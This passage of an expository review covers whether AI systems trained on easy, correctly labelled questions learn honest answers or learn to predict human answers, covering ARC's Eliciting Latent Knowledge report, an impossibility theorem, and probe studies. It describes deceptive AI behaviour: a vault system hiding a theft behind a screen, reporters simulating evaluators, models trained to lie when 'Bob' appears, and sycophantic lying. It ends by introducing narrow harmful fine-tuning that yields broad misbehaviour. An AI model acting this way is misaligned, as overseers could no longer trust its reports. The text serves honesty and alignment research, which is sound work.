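A second experiment, with 1,027 people and matching networks, tested the effect of earlier learning. Before the main task, some learners practised a rule that used one feature, and others practised a rule that combined two. After the one-feature task, the networks represented the insects almost entirely along a single dimension. They were slightly worse at learning exceptions from a constant mixture, and gained nearly three times as much when the exceptions were added gradually. People showed a similar pattern.

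Rubruck and colleagues suggest that simple training compresses away features that seem irrelevant. These features then have little effect on the network's answers, so gradient descent gets only a weak signal to restore them. Freezing the networks' internal representations removed the difference between the two kinds of training, which supports this explanation.

In these experiments, the models stopped using the simple rule when they were trained on labelled exceptions. Trainers who have only easy examples can't get past the first block, and training for longer on those examples would not lead the model to recover the features it needs for hard cases.

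## Answering honestly or predicting human answers

When people label every easy question correctly, a model can fit the labels by giving the true answers or by predicting what people would say. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how trainers could make sure the model learns to give the true answers. Their report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. By *latent knowledge* they mean facts that a model represents internally but people can't see for themselves.

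### The diamond and the camera

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main component is a *predictor*, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would judge to be good. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The footage would then look fine even if a thief took the diamond.

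To predict this footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the screen somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal values to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can't label answers for plans they don't understand, but they can train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it also answers hard questions correctly.

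In the report's simplified version, the predictor and the people who label the footage both use *Bayes nets*, sets of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A *direct translator* computes the people's variable from the predictor's variables by finding the diamond's coordinates and checking whether they lie inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

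| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain sight | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief puts up a crooked screen | The diamond and the edge of a screen | No | No |
| A thief puts up a perfect screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

The first three cases are easy, and both reporters answer them correctly. The reporters differ only on the last case, which people would label wrongly. If the training labels contain mistakes that a model can predict, the human simulator fits the labels better than the other reporter does.

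Better labels can rule out some reporters that simulate people, but not all of them. If the person who planned the tampering labelled the footage, the labels would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But they would still fit a reporter that simulates a very careful viewer who checks for every trick a person might think of. If AI assistants taught people more about the vault, a reporter could simulate the better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues therefore also looked for a prior that favours the direct translator.

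They tested each idea by looking for any situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce the wrong reporter. Such a counterexample shows that the idea isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### How many bits each reporter takes

Before the report appeared, Christiano argued that the human simulator may be simpler than the direct translator. A model that predicts events in the world usually has to predict what people do, so it already contains a model of people. To predict the labels, a reporter only needs to point to the part of this model that represents what someone would write down. A direct translator needs rules that connect the model's internal variables with words, and the meanings of words contain a lot of information that can't be compressed.

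Christiano illustrated this with made-up figures. The model of the world takes N bits, perhaps a trillion. The human simulator adds 1,000 bits and the direct translator adds 10,000. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, the simulator starts out 2^9,000 (about 10^2,709) times as probable as the translator. Correct labels for easy questions leave this ratio unchanged.

The direct translator is expensive partly because it describes language twice, once in the translation rules and once in the model of people, who speak the language. Christiano proposed a training method that would remove the duplication. The model has two *heads*, or outputs, one for each kind of reporter, and we can think of training as choosing its contents in two stages:

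1. Choose half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions, and choose both heads. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Choose the rest of the world model at random, and keep trying until the two heads agree on all the easy questions.

The requirement to agree saves bits in the second stage. Naming one of 1,024 candidates takes ten bits, but if everyone knows that the right one passes a test that only one candidate in eight passes, naming it takes seven. Here most of the candidates would describe people who speak gibberish, so the heads would almost never agree. If only one candidate in 2^10,000 passes, the second stage takes N/2 − 10,000 bits, and the total is

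(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

This equals the total for the human simulator alone. The figure of 2^10,000 is based on the assumption that a randomly chosen model of people would use language correctly about as often as randomly chosen translation rules would. Nobody could carry out that many trials, so Christiano hoped to approximate the result with a modified form of gradient descent.

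Even if this method works, it can only recover the bits used to specify the direct translator, so the translator ties at best.

### Breaking the tie with better labels

To break the tie, Christiano added a second way of labelling. In the ordinary process, a person answers the question. In the careful process, people also examine other recordings, compare many witnesses and use AI assistants. The trainers build a small dataset on which the ordinary process is always right. They then build a larger one by adding some cases where the ordinary process is wrong and the careful process catches the error. The two heads must agree on the small dataset, but only the first head has to fit the large one.

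Each head could turn out to be a direct translator, a simulator of the ordinary process or a simulator of the careful process. Christiano supposed that these take 10,000, 1,000 and 2,000 bits. An ordinary simulator can't be the first head, because it gets some of the large dataset wrong. That leaves six pairs:

| First head | Second head | Bits for both heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total above N |
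|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Ordinary simulator | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Direct translator | Careful simulator | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Direct translator | Direct translator | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Careful simulator | Ordinary simulator | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Careful simulator | Careful simulator | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Careful simulator | Direct translator | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

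The cheapest pair has a direct translator as its first head, so the model would answer honestly. Christiano called the assumptions behind this result somewhat heroic. They include the following:

- Honest answers match every label in both datasets.
- Simulating the careful process takes more bits than simulating the ordinary one, and this remains true for a model that already has the direct translator.
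- The small dataset is varied enough for agreement on it to recover all 10,000 bits.
- The two labelling processes agree on the small dataset in more than one in 2^1,000 of the possible world models. If agreement were rarer, the fourth pair would save more bits and could win.

The first assumption is especially fragile. Suppose the careful process makes a mistake that its simulator predicts with near certainty, while the direct translator gives the wrong label a probability of one in a thousand. The translator loses about ten bits to the simulator on that label, so about 100 such mistakes would cancel a 1,000-bit lead. Christiano suggested training only on comparisons where people are confident that one answer is better, and using the model's explanations to find mistakes.

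Christiano later described a case that the method probably doesn't handle. A reporter could infer from the predicted footage which everyday events would normally produce it. This gives the same wrong answers as simulating a person, but it requires only a simple model of the world and no model of how people answer questions. A direct translator has to specify how the predictor's variables correspond to that simple model, and the correspondence might take more bits than the model.

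### Penalties on length and time

The simplest way to change the prior is to penalise complicated reporters. Christiano and colleagues give an argument that this would favour the direct translator. If the reporter has to include its own copy of the human Bayes net, a human simulator needs the whole net and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. A translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, and a translator for a single question needs only a few concepts. The earlier bit counts favour the human simulator because they were calculated on the assumption that the predictor already contains a model of people.

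The counterexample is a very large predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translator has to pick out the ones that are people. If it represents molecules, the translator must first group them into objects, and if it represents atoms or physical fields, the translator needs further steps. The human Bayes net stays the same size in every case. For example, if the simulator takes 5,000 bits and each extra step adds 1,000 bits to the translator, the simulator is shorter after five steps.

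There are several reasons to doubt this. As the report acknowledges, the physical world has only finite complexity, so the series of steps can't continue forever. Predicting a burglary also takes much less computation when people and diamonds are represented directly than when atoms are simulated, so a larger predictor need not be further from human concepts. In addition, the simulated people have help from AI assistants, which should improve as trainers use more computing power, so the human model would grow too. Christiano partly accepted this point, but thought there might be an upper limit on what people can come to understand. The assistants might also share most of their weights with the predictor, in which case simulating them would take few extra bits.

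Another option is a *speed prior*, which favours rules that need less computation. The human simulator has to do inference in the human Bayes net for every question, while the translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, the translator might have to consult many of them. If the training questions are easy to reason about, the simulator's running time stays fixed as the predictor grows, so the simulator eventually becomes faster than the translator.

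This counterexample depends on the training questions. If some of them require hard reasoning that the predictor has already done, the translator can reuse that reasoning, while the simulator has to repeat it. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because if the footage shows an encrypted message, neither reporter may be able to read it. Christiano and colleagues considered this approach more promising than those they had discussed earlier, but left open whether a suitable dataset exists.

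A related penalty would apply to reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's calculation. A translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has computed it, while a simulator normally needs the finished footage. But if a thief first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the thief takes it. A reporter that stops at that point would answer sooner than the translator but wrongly report that the diamond is safe.

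### Reporters that work with many predictors

A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. If the translator finds the diamond by comparing the 38th and 187th variables, it will give nonsense when attached to a predictor that stores something else in those variables. A human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising a reporter more the more predictors it works with.

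A human simulator could avoid this penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and outputting nonsense if it isn't the expected one. The check would take many bits if it had to include a full copy of a complicated predictor. But a predictor can be enormous and still have a short description, for example if it applies a few physical laws to a vast number of atoms. If trainers estimate the number of predictors from the smallest one that works, the simulator can avoid the penalty by checking only the predictor's size.

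A later proposal avoids both tricks by using a *circuit prior*, which halves a rule's probability for each extra logic gate needed to compute it. A loop that runs a million times is short to write down, but the circuit needs a separate copy of its gates for each pass, so a circuit prior also penalises long computations. Under this proposal, a reporter's cost is

gates in the reporter + gates in the predictor − gates in the smallest predictor with which the reporter still gives the right training answers.

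The last two terms measure how much of the predictor is left to specify once we know that the reporter works with it. Suppose the predictor has 10 million gates, of which 1 million model people. The translator has 12 million gates and needs the whole predictor, so its total is 12 + 10 − 10 = 12 million. The simulator has 5 million gates and needs only the part that models people, so its total is 5 + 10 − 1 = 14 million. This prior therefore favors the translator, although a plain circuit prior would favor the simulator.

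Checking the predictor gate by gate doesn't help the simulator here, because each gate it checks adds one gate to the reporter and saves at most one elsewhere. A more efficient check might use fewer gates, and no proof rules that out. The proposal also fails if translation takes too many gates. With a 20-million-gate translator, the simulator would be favored again.

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas and, according to its *ELK prize results*, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. One family of proposals would penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a thief puts up the screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator reports a theft each time, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe" once the screen goes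 up too fast to be seen. Trainers can use this difference only if they know when two situations are nearly the same, and the predictor's internal values might not show it. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning while barely changing the text. A direct translator for that predictor would also have to change its answers abruptly.

### Separating goals from mistakes

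Relying on simplicity causes a similar difficulty when a machine tries to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and p is a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The pair fits if p(R) equals the person's observed behaviour.

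Suppose someone sets an alarm for six every evening and then sleeps until eight. Most people would say that this person wants to get up early but lacks willpower in the morning. At least three other pairs fit equally well:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the goals are.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly this, including the useless alarm.
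- The person is perfectly irrational, hates doing this and always chooses the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these three explanations are nearly as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. Given any such pair (p, R), a short program can apply p to R to get the behaviour, and another can turn the behaviour into one of the three. If these steps add at most c bits, each of the three is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair. They also prove that reversing both the goals and the planner gives a pair of similar length, since two negations add few bits. The same person could therefore want to sleep late and be bad at pursuing that goal.

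These results still allow the sensible explanation to be the most probable. If c is 20, it could be about a million times as probable as each of the others. But when descriptions are this close in length, which one is shorter can depend on the programming language, as it does for green and grue.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the simplest ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation. In one experiment, for example, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so the explanation has to answer many questions that behaviour alone does not settle.

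The shortest description of the behaviour might already include goals and biases, in which case specifying them would take no extra bits. Armstrong and Mindermann can't rule this out, but they point out that nobody has found a simple procedure that extracts sensible goals from behaviour. I take that as moderate evidence for their conjecture.

In the vault example, one correct label for a hard case would distinguish the two reporters. Here all the pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so even complete knowledge of what people do wouldn't distinguish them. The choice between pairs matters once a machine acts on the goals it has inferred. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs some assumptions about what people value or what counts as rational, and that people must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's goals.

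### The impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the vault problem. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if the model considers it the most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally be honest but wrong. They show that truthful and honest answers coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones.

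In practice an evaluator decides which answers to reward, and the evaluator can be wrong. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, but would make some in other conditions.
- The training method is *indifferent* between models that perform optimally in training, meaning that it may output any of them, for all the developers know.

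The method may therefore output a model that simulates the evaluator. The proof compares a goal that rewards the most probable true answer with one that rewards the answer the evaluator believes. In training these answers are always the same, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals. A model that is optimal for the second goal in all conditions is thus also optimal for the first goal in training, and the method may output it. Where the evaluator is wrong, this model gives the evaluator's answer instead of the true one.

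The paper summarizes this result as showing that no training method that uses feedback and "depends only on agent behaviour" can produce an honest model with certainty. The qualification "with certainty" matters because a method counts as indifferent if it may output either kind of model, even if it produces a direct translator in 999 runs out of 1,000. The theorem implies that such a method could produce a simulator, but does not establish how often it would.

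The restriction to behaviour also leaves two possibilities open. Trainers could examine a model's internal workings and reward it for using the right ones, as several of ARC's proposals do. Alternatively, a method could score only the answers but have an inductive bias that rules out the simulator. If the developers knew this, the method would not be indifferent, so the theorem would not apply. We therefore can't infer from the theorem, or from the earlier counting of consistent rules, which answers a real network will give.

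Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result for evaluators who make mistakes in training. If a model can predict some of these mistakes, every model that performs optimally in training is dishonest, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward. But real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and under MDL a learner would ignore a few mistakes if predicting them took more bits than it saved.

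Both results assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables. They therefore leave out the problem of translating between different concepts, which gives rise to many of ARC's counterexamples. Friedl and colleagues suggest that this problem could make honesty hard even to define, since a question might refer to something with no counterpart in the model.

### Why a pretrained model might answer honestly

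The most hopeful possibility is that the direct translator is much simpler than Christiano's figures suggest. The 10,000 bits specify rules that connect internal variables with words. A model pretrained on text has already learned many of these connections, because they help it predict what comes next. To answer honestly, it might only need to point to its existing representation of what is true. Carlsmith's rough estimate for pointing to a concept was about 50 bits, so the 9,000-bit gap could shrink to a few dozen bits, and either rule could be the simpler one.

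A single representation of truth could help a model predict many kinds of text, such as correct calculations, working computer code and accurate news reports. People's mistakes vary more by person and subject, so predicting them might take more information. But pretraining also teaches a model what people believe, so specifying "what the person labelling this would say" might take just as little information. A difference of even a few dozen bits could determine which rule the model learns, so knowing that both are short doesn't settle the question.

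Some researchers expect a model that answers honestly early in training to keep doing so, because each improvement in its abilities requires only a small change in how it translates what it knows into answers. The Alignment Research Center describes a proposal based on this idea, in which trainers build a series of increasingly capable predictors and make each reporter by slightly modifying the previous one. Its counterexample is a predictor that gradually adopts a completely new way of representing the world. To stay honest, the reporter would need a second set of translation rules, and learning to simulate people may be a smaller change. The reporter could then answer honestly about some facts and simulate people for others.

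That counterexample assumes that the predictor doesn't learn to translate between its old and new representations for its own use. A language model that often combines several ways of describing the same thing might well learn such a translation, and a reporter could then reuse it. Christiano and colleagues also accept that existing language models may mostly use human concepts, although they think some of the models' reasoning may be quite alien and may become more so. Experiments with easy training questions can test which kind of answer pretraining favours, but mostly on facts that people have already written about. A new way of fooling a camera would be a harder test, because the model would have had less practice at connecting it with ordinary words.

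## Language models trained on easy questions with correct labels

Pretraining may make honest answers and predictions of human answers almost equally short to specify, so we need experiments to find out which one a model learns from easy questions. Most experiments measure only accuracy on hard questions. A few use questions where two named rules give different answers.

### How much of the benefit easy examples recover

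Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested Llama 2, a 2023 language model with 70 billion weights, on hard questions. They gave it no examples, a few easy examples or a few hard ones, with correct answers, and calculated

share recovered = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none).

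If accuracy were 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples would recover 80% of the benefit. These are the results with eight or ten examples in the prompt, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard examples and test questions | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
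| Trivia (StrategyQA) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Every figure except the one for school science is imprecise, partly because examples of any kind often raised accuracy only slightly. Across all the MMLU questions, ten examples raised it from 48.3% to 56.8%, so an error of one percentage point in the easy-example score changes the share recovered by about 12 percentage points.

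Very easy examples helped less. On the college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples recovered 57%. But easy examples can be the better choice when people often mislabel hard ones. In one MMLU test, easy examples worked better than hard ones once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Hase and colleagues suggest the model already has the relevant knowledge, and that easy examples encourage it to answer from an internal representation of truth that works at every level of difficulty. They doubt the examples only teach the answer format, because accuracy varied with the examples' difficulty even when the format stayed the same. They couldn't rule out that some of the test questions were in Llama 2's pretraining data.

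### Difficulty scores from thousands of models

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found much less transfer, using a measure of difficulty based on models' mistakes. The researchers collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six sets of questions. They then applied *Item Response Theory*, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, so that

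probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model answers a question correctly half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and 88% of the time when its ability is two units higher.

The researchers divided each set into ten groups by difficulty. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on questions of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below its level before this training.

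Human measures of difficulty correlated weakly with these scores. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of steps in another. Questions that people call hard therefore include many that are easy for models, which may explain some of the transfer that Hase and colleagues found.

The two studies also use different baselines. If a model scores 80% without training and 81% after training on either easy or hard questions, easy training recovers 100% of the gain from hard training, but that gain is only one point. Both results can therefore be correct. For trainers, a hard question is one that people can't label reliably, and human measures of difficulty fit that definition better than a count of models' mistakes does.

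### What accuracy leaves open

Researchers can score a model on hard questions only if someone knows the answers, so a model that gives true answers and one that predicts what a well-informed expert would write could both get full marks. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because a model might follow the intended rule but lack the knowledge to answer correctly.

A model can also reach high accuracy on familiar questions with a method that doesn't work more broadly. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out the shortest time needed to finish a set of tasks, some of them in parallel. Models trained on problems written as graphs or computer code usually did well on the form they were trained on, but didn't reliably solve the same problems in plain language.

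### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

Researchers can train a model to say false things in order to separate what it represents as true from what it says. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues used 12 datasets to train models that make systematic errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and answer correctly when it contains "Alice".

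The researchers then used *linear probes*, which multiply each of a model's internal values by a weight and add up the results to get a score. Training changes only the probe's weights. If the probe trains only on Alice's easy questions, at least two rules fit the labels, "this answer is correct" and "the model will give this answer", but they give different labels on Bob's questions.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every false answer above every true one gives 0. Their best method, which compared the model's internal values for the same question with two different answers, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the probe's training questions. For example, if the model's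 own answers scored 0.95 for Alice and 0.15 for Bob, the gap would be 0.8, and a probe that recovered 75% of it would score 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75.

So the probes mostly found the intended rule, although the labels fitted both rules. They did so most reliably in the middle layers. Values near the output determine what the model says, so a probe there is more likely to pick up the answer the model is about to give.

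This is encouraging evidence that knowledge can be read from a model, but the setup is artificial. If Bob's sums were always one too high, for example, computing the correct sum would help the model predict his answer. A model might predict a person's sincere mistake without ever computing the correct answer. The experiment also trained only a probe on a fixed model, and training the whole model on easy questions could favour a different rule.

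### Truth probes and negated sentences

Other probes learn a rule that only resembles truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on other kinds of statement. In a Llama model with 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind from layer 4 on. But probes from layers 4 to 10 misclassified almost all negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

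A rule such as "the city and country belong together" would produce this result. It gives the right answer for every sentence without "not" and the wrong answer for every sentence with it. Probes trained on the same sentences and labels in the middle layers learned a rule that handled negation, so which rule a probe learned depended on the layer.

Probes trained on easy tasks also failed on harder ones. Some statements gave the number of listed cities that are in a particular country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model's internal values therefore contained usable information about the harder statements, but the probe didn't learn to use it from the easy examples. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

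Asking the model whether each statement was correct improved some results. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic were weak on simple facts without this kind of prompt, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 16 models, also concludes that probes trained to separate true from false statements often pick up correlated features. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect *sycophantic* lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together, including sycophantic lies, did well on each. A general truth direction therefore exists in that model, but narrow training data don't identify it. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the other types in models that had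 only been pretrained than in chat models, so later training can also change what a probe finds.

### Features that displace truth

*Salience* is how readily training or probing picks up a feature that a model already represents. Canavan and colleagues used it to explain why some irrelevant features mislead a method more than others. They tested several ways of getting a pretrained model to judge mathematics solutions. One was an easy-to-hard probe, trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Others used no labels (*unsupervised* methods). One of these searches the model's internal values for a direction along which "this claim is true" and "this claim is false" get confident and opposite scores.

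Each test problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers picked one of the two at random and added an irrelevant feature:

| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a professor agrees with this solution's answer | Most methods lost over 10 percentage points |
| Extra or altered punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Most stayed within 2 points |

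Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had the largest effect because it is the most salient of the three. But outside this test, a professor's opinion is good evidence about the right answer, so a model judging correctness could reasonably give it some weight. Part of the drop may therefore not come from the wrong rule. Punctuation and tense are cleaner tests, and their effects were small.

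A clearer failure is the tendency to judge political statements by their leaning instead of their factual correctness. Only ensembles built from the directions along which the internal values varied most avoided it. Similarly, when the question was whether online comments were sexually explicit, the answers tended to depend on whether the comments were toxic.

A probe trained on number comparisons could detect politics if it gave truth a weight of 1 and political leaning a weight of 0.2, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. Leaning doesn't vary among number comparisons, so the second weight wouldn't reduce the probe's accuracy on them. If leaning varied ten times as much as truth among political statements, it would contribute twice as much as truth to the differences in their scores.

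Training on easy questions sometimes worked well. With a 70-billion-weight model, the probe trained on number comparisons distinguished malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87. With an 8-billion-weight model, the AUROC was only 0.67. The study didn't test *fine-tuning*, which continues training the model's own weights.

### Questions without a definite answer

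A rule learned from easy questions must also handle questions that have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and value judgements in between.

They measured this as the share of the variance in all the scores that came from variation among the mathematics scores, weighting both kinds of question equally. Suppose half the solutions score +1 and half −1. The share is 100% if every value judgement scores 0, and 50% if the value judgements also split evenly between +1 and −1.

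Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method had a share below 60%, so these methods were about as confident about value judgements as about arithmetic. The mixture of mathematics and value judgements is unrealistic, and some methods separated the two by topic. But labels of "true" and "false" on easy questions don't specify when a model should decline to choose, so answering overconfidently is another rule that fits the labels.

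### Switching rules during pretraining

The rule a model picks up from easy examples can change repeatedly during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied *checkpoints* (versions of a model saved throughout training) that the models' developers had released. They gave each checkpoint a prompt with examples that fit two rules, followed by a question to which the rules give different answers.

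In one test, the prompt contained 32 simple arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32. The next problem might be 68 − 62. A model that does the arithmetic answers 6, while one that continues the pattern answers 33. OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, got 81% of these final problems right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens. It got 0% right at 2.19 trillion tokens and 81.7% right at 2.21 trillion.

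Another test examined whether models judge claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. All the examples in the prompt were obvious, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims included surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and common misconceptions. Models again moved back and forth between the two rules as training continued. The labels on the easy examples were correct and the hard claims were ones that people often get wrong, so the test is close to the choice between honesty and predicting human answers. However, a model can judge whether a claim sounds plausible without predicting any particular person's answer.

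Wen and colleagues call this *mode-hopping* and tested several ordinary explanations:

- **Noisy evaluation.** Accuracy on ten standard datasets stayed stable across the same checkpoints.
- **A misleading measure.** Accuracy can jump when probabilities change only slightly, but the swings also appeared in the probabilities themselves.
- **Unstable optimisation.** One further training step barely changed the answers, even with a large step size. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.
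- **Too little training.** The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much data as a standard rule recommends for their size.

Their own explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and general methods compete for it with the shallow ones learned earlier. The data in each stretch of training may then determine which methods the model uses. The larger models followed the general rule more often, which supports this explanation. The researchers also continued training one checkpoint on data that had coincided with either better or worse performance on the arithmetic test in the original run. The model settled into calculating when trained on the data associated with better performance, and into continuing the pattern when trained on the data associated with worse performance. It kept switching when the data were chosen at random. This is good evidence that the data affect which rule the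 model follows, but only indirect evidence about capacity.

Checkpoints also didn't behave consistently across tasks, so a checkpoint that passes one test of this kind may fail another. Across checkpoints, performance on two sets of film reviews with deliberately reversed labels had a correlation of only 0.43, and the correlation between judging sentiment and judging topics was near zero.

The differences could persist after pretraining. Wen and colleagues chose a checkpoint that had done well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that had done badly, at 4.9 trillion, and trained both further on mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

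### Salience and simplicity

Salience could be a form of simplicity relative to a pretrained model, since a more salient feature might take fewer bits to specify. Small differences in description length would be enough to explain large changes in behaviour. If a model's probability of learning a rule were proportional to the rule's weight under a simplicity prior, a change of less than nine bits would shift the odds from 4 to 1 in favour of calculating to 99 to 1 in favour of the pattern.

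But salience also depends on how strongly a feature affects the model's internal values, which is different from its description length. If a feature changes those values by an amount s, a probe needs a weight of about 1/s to change its score by one. A penalty on squared weights then scales as 1/s², so a feature ten times as strong incurs a hundredth of the penalty. In a simple network, we could double a feature's strength in one layer and halve all the later weights that multiply it. The network would compute exactly the same function, and specifying the feature would take about as many bits as before, but a new probe would pick it up more easily.

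The results on negated sentences fit this second account. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses with negation, and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38% and the other for about 10%, and the probes followed the direction that reverses. The shares were equal at layer 12. In the middle layers, where the probes handled negation correctly, the direction that doesn't reverse was stronger.

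Salience therefore seems to be separate from description length, though salient rules often have short descriptions. On present evidence, it also can't be reduced to existing measures of a network's complexity. Wen and colleagues tested whether seven such measures, based on a model's internal values and gradients, could predict which checkpoints would follow the general rule. The average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but the researchers had picked the best layer for each dataset, and a random measure chosen in the same way reached 0.4. Checkpoints that generalised well could look either simple or complex by these measures.

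### Measuring salience in advance

Canavan and colleagues inferred salience from drops in accuracy, then used salience to explain the same drops. "More salient" then means only "more often learned", just as "simpler" can end up meaning only "more probable". To use salience to predict what a model will learn, we need to measure it before training the model on the ambiguous examples.

One option is to compare the directions of two probes, one trained on the easy task and one on the hard task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.59 between how similar the directions are and how well the probes transfer. But training the second probe requires correct labels for the hard task, which trainers don't have.

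A more practical option is to measure how quickly a model learns each feature on its own. Marty and colleagues did this for colour and shape in small image classifiers, and their measurements were good predictors of when the classifiers would switch between the two. For a language model, trainers could collect claims that many people get wrong but experts are sure about. They could train one probe to predict which claims are true and another to predict which ones most people believe, then count how many labels each probe needs. If the belief probe needs fewer, we should expect easy questions, where truth and belief agree, to teach the model to report what most people believe.

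Nobody in these studies has run that test on a language model. It would cover only mistakes that people have already discovered, and the results might not carry over to questions that nobody can judge. Trainers would also have to run it on the exact checkpoint they planned to use, since 20 billion tokens of further pretraining reversed which rule OLMo3-32B learned.

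## Narrow harmful advice and the broad rule models learn from it

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves as well as what it reports as true, and the examples can again fit more than one rule. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, describe a chatbot that gives convincing wrong medical advice to test medical students but stays truthful when it grades their answers. Its developers could fine-tune a chat model on thousands of medical questions with harmful answers. At least two rules fit such data:

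- The *narrow rule* is to give bad advice on medical questions and otherwise behave as before.
- The *broad rule* is to behave badly whatever the question.

The developers want the narrow rule. The two rules agree on every training question, but they differ when someone asks about investments or politics.

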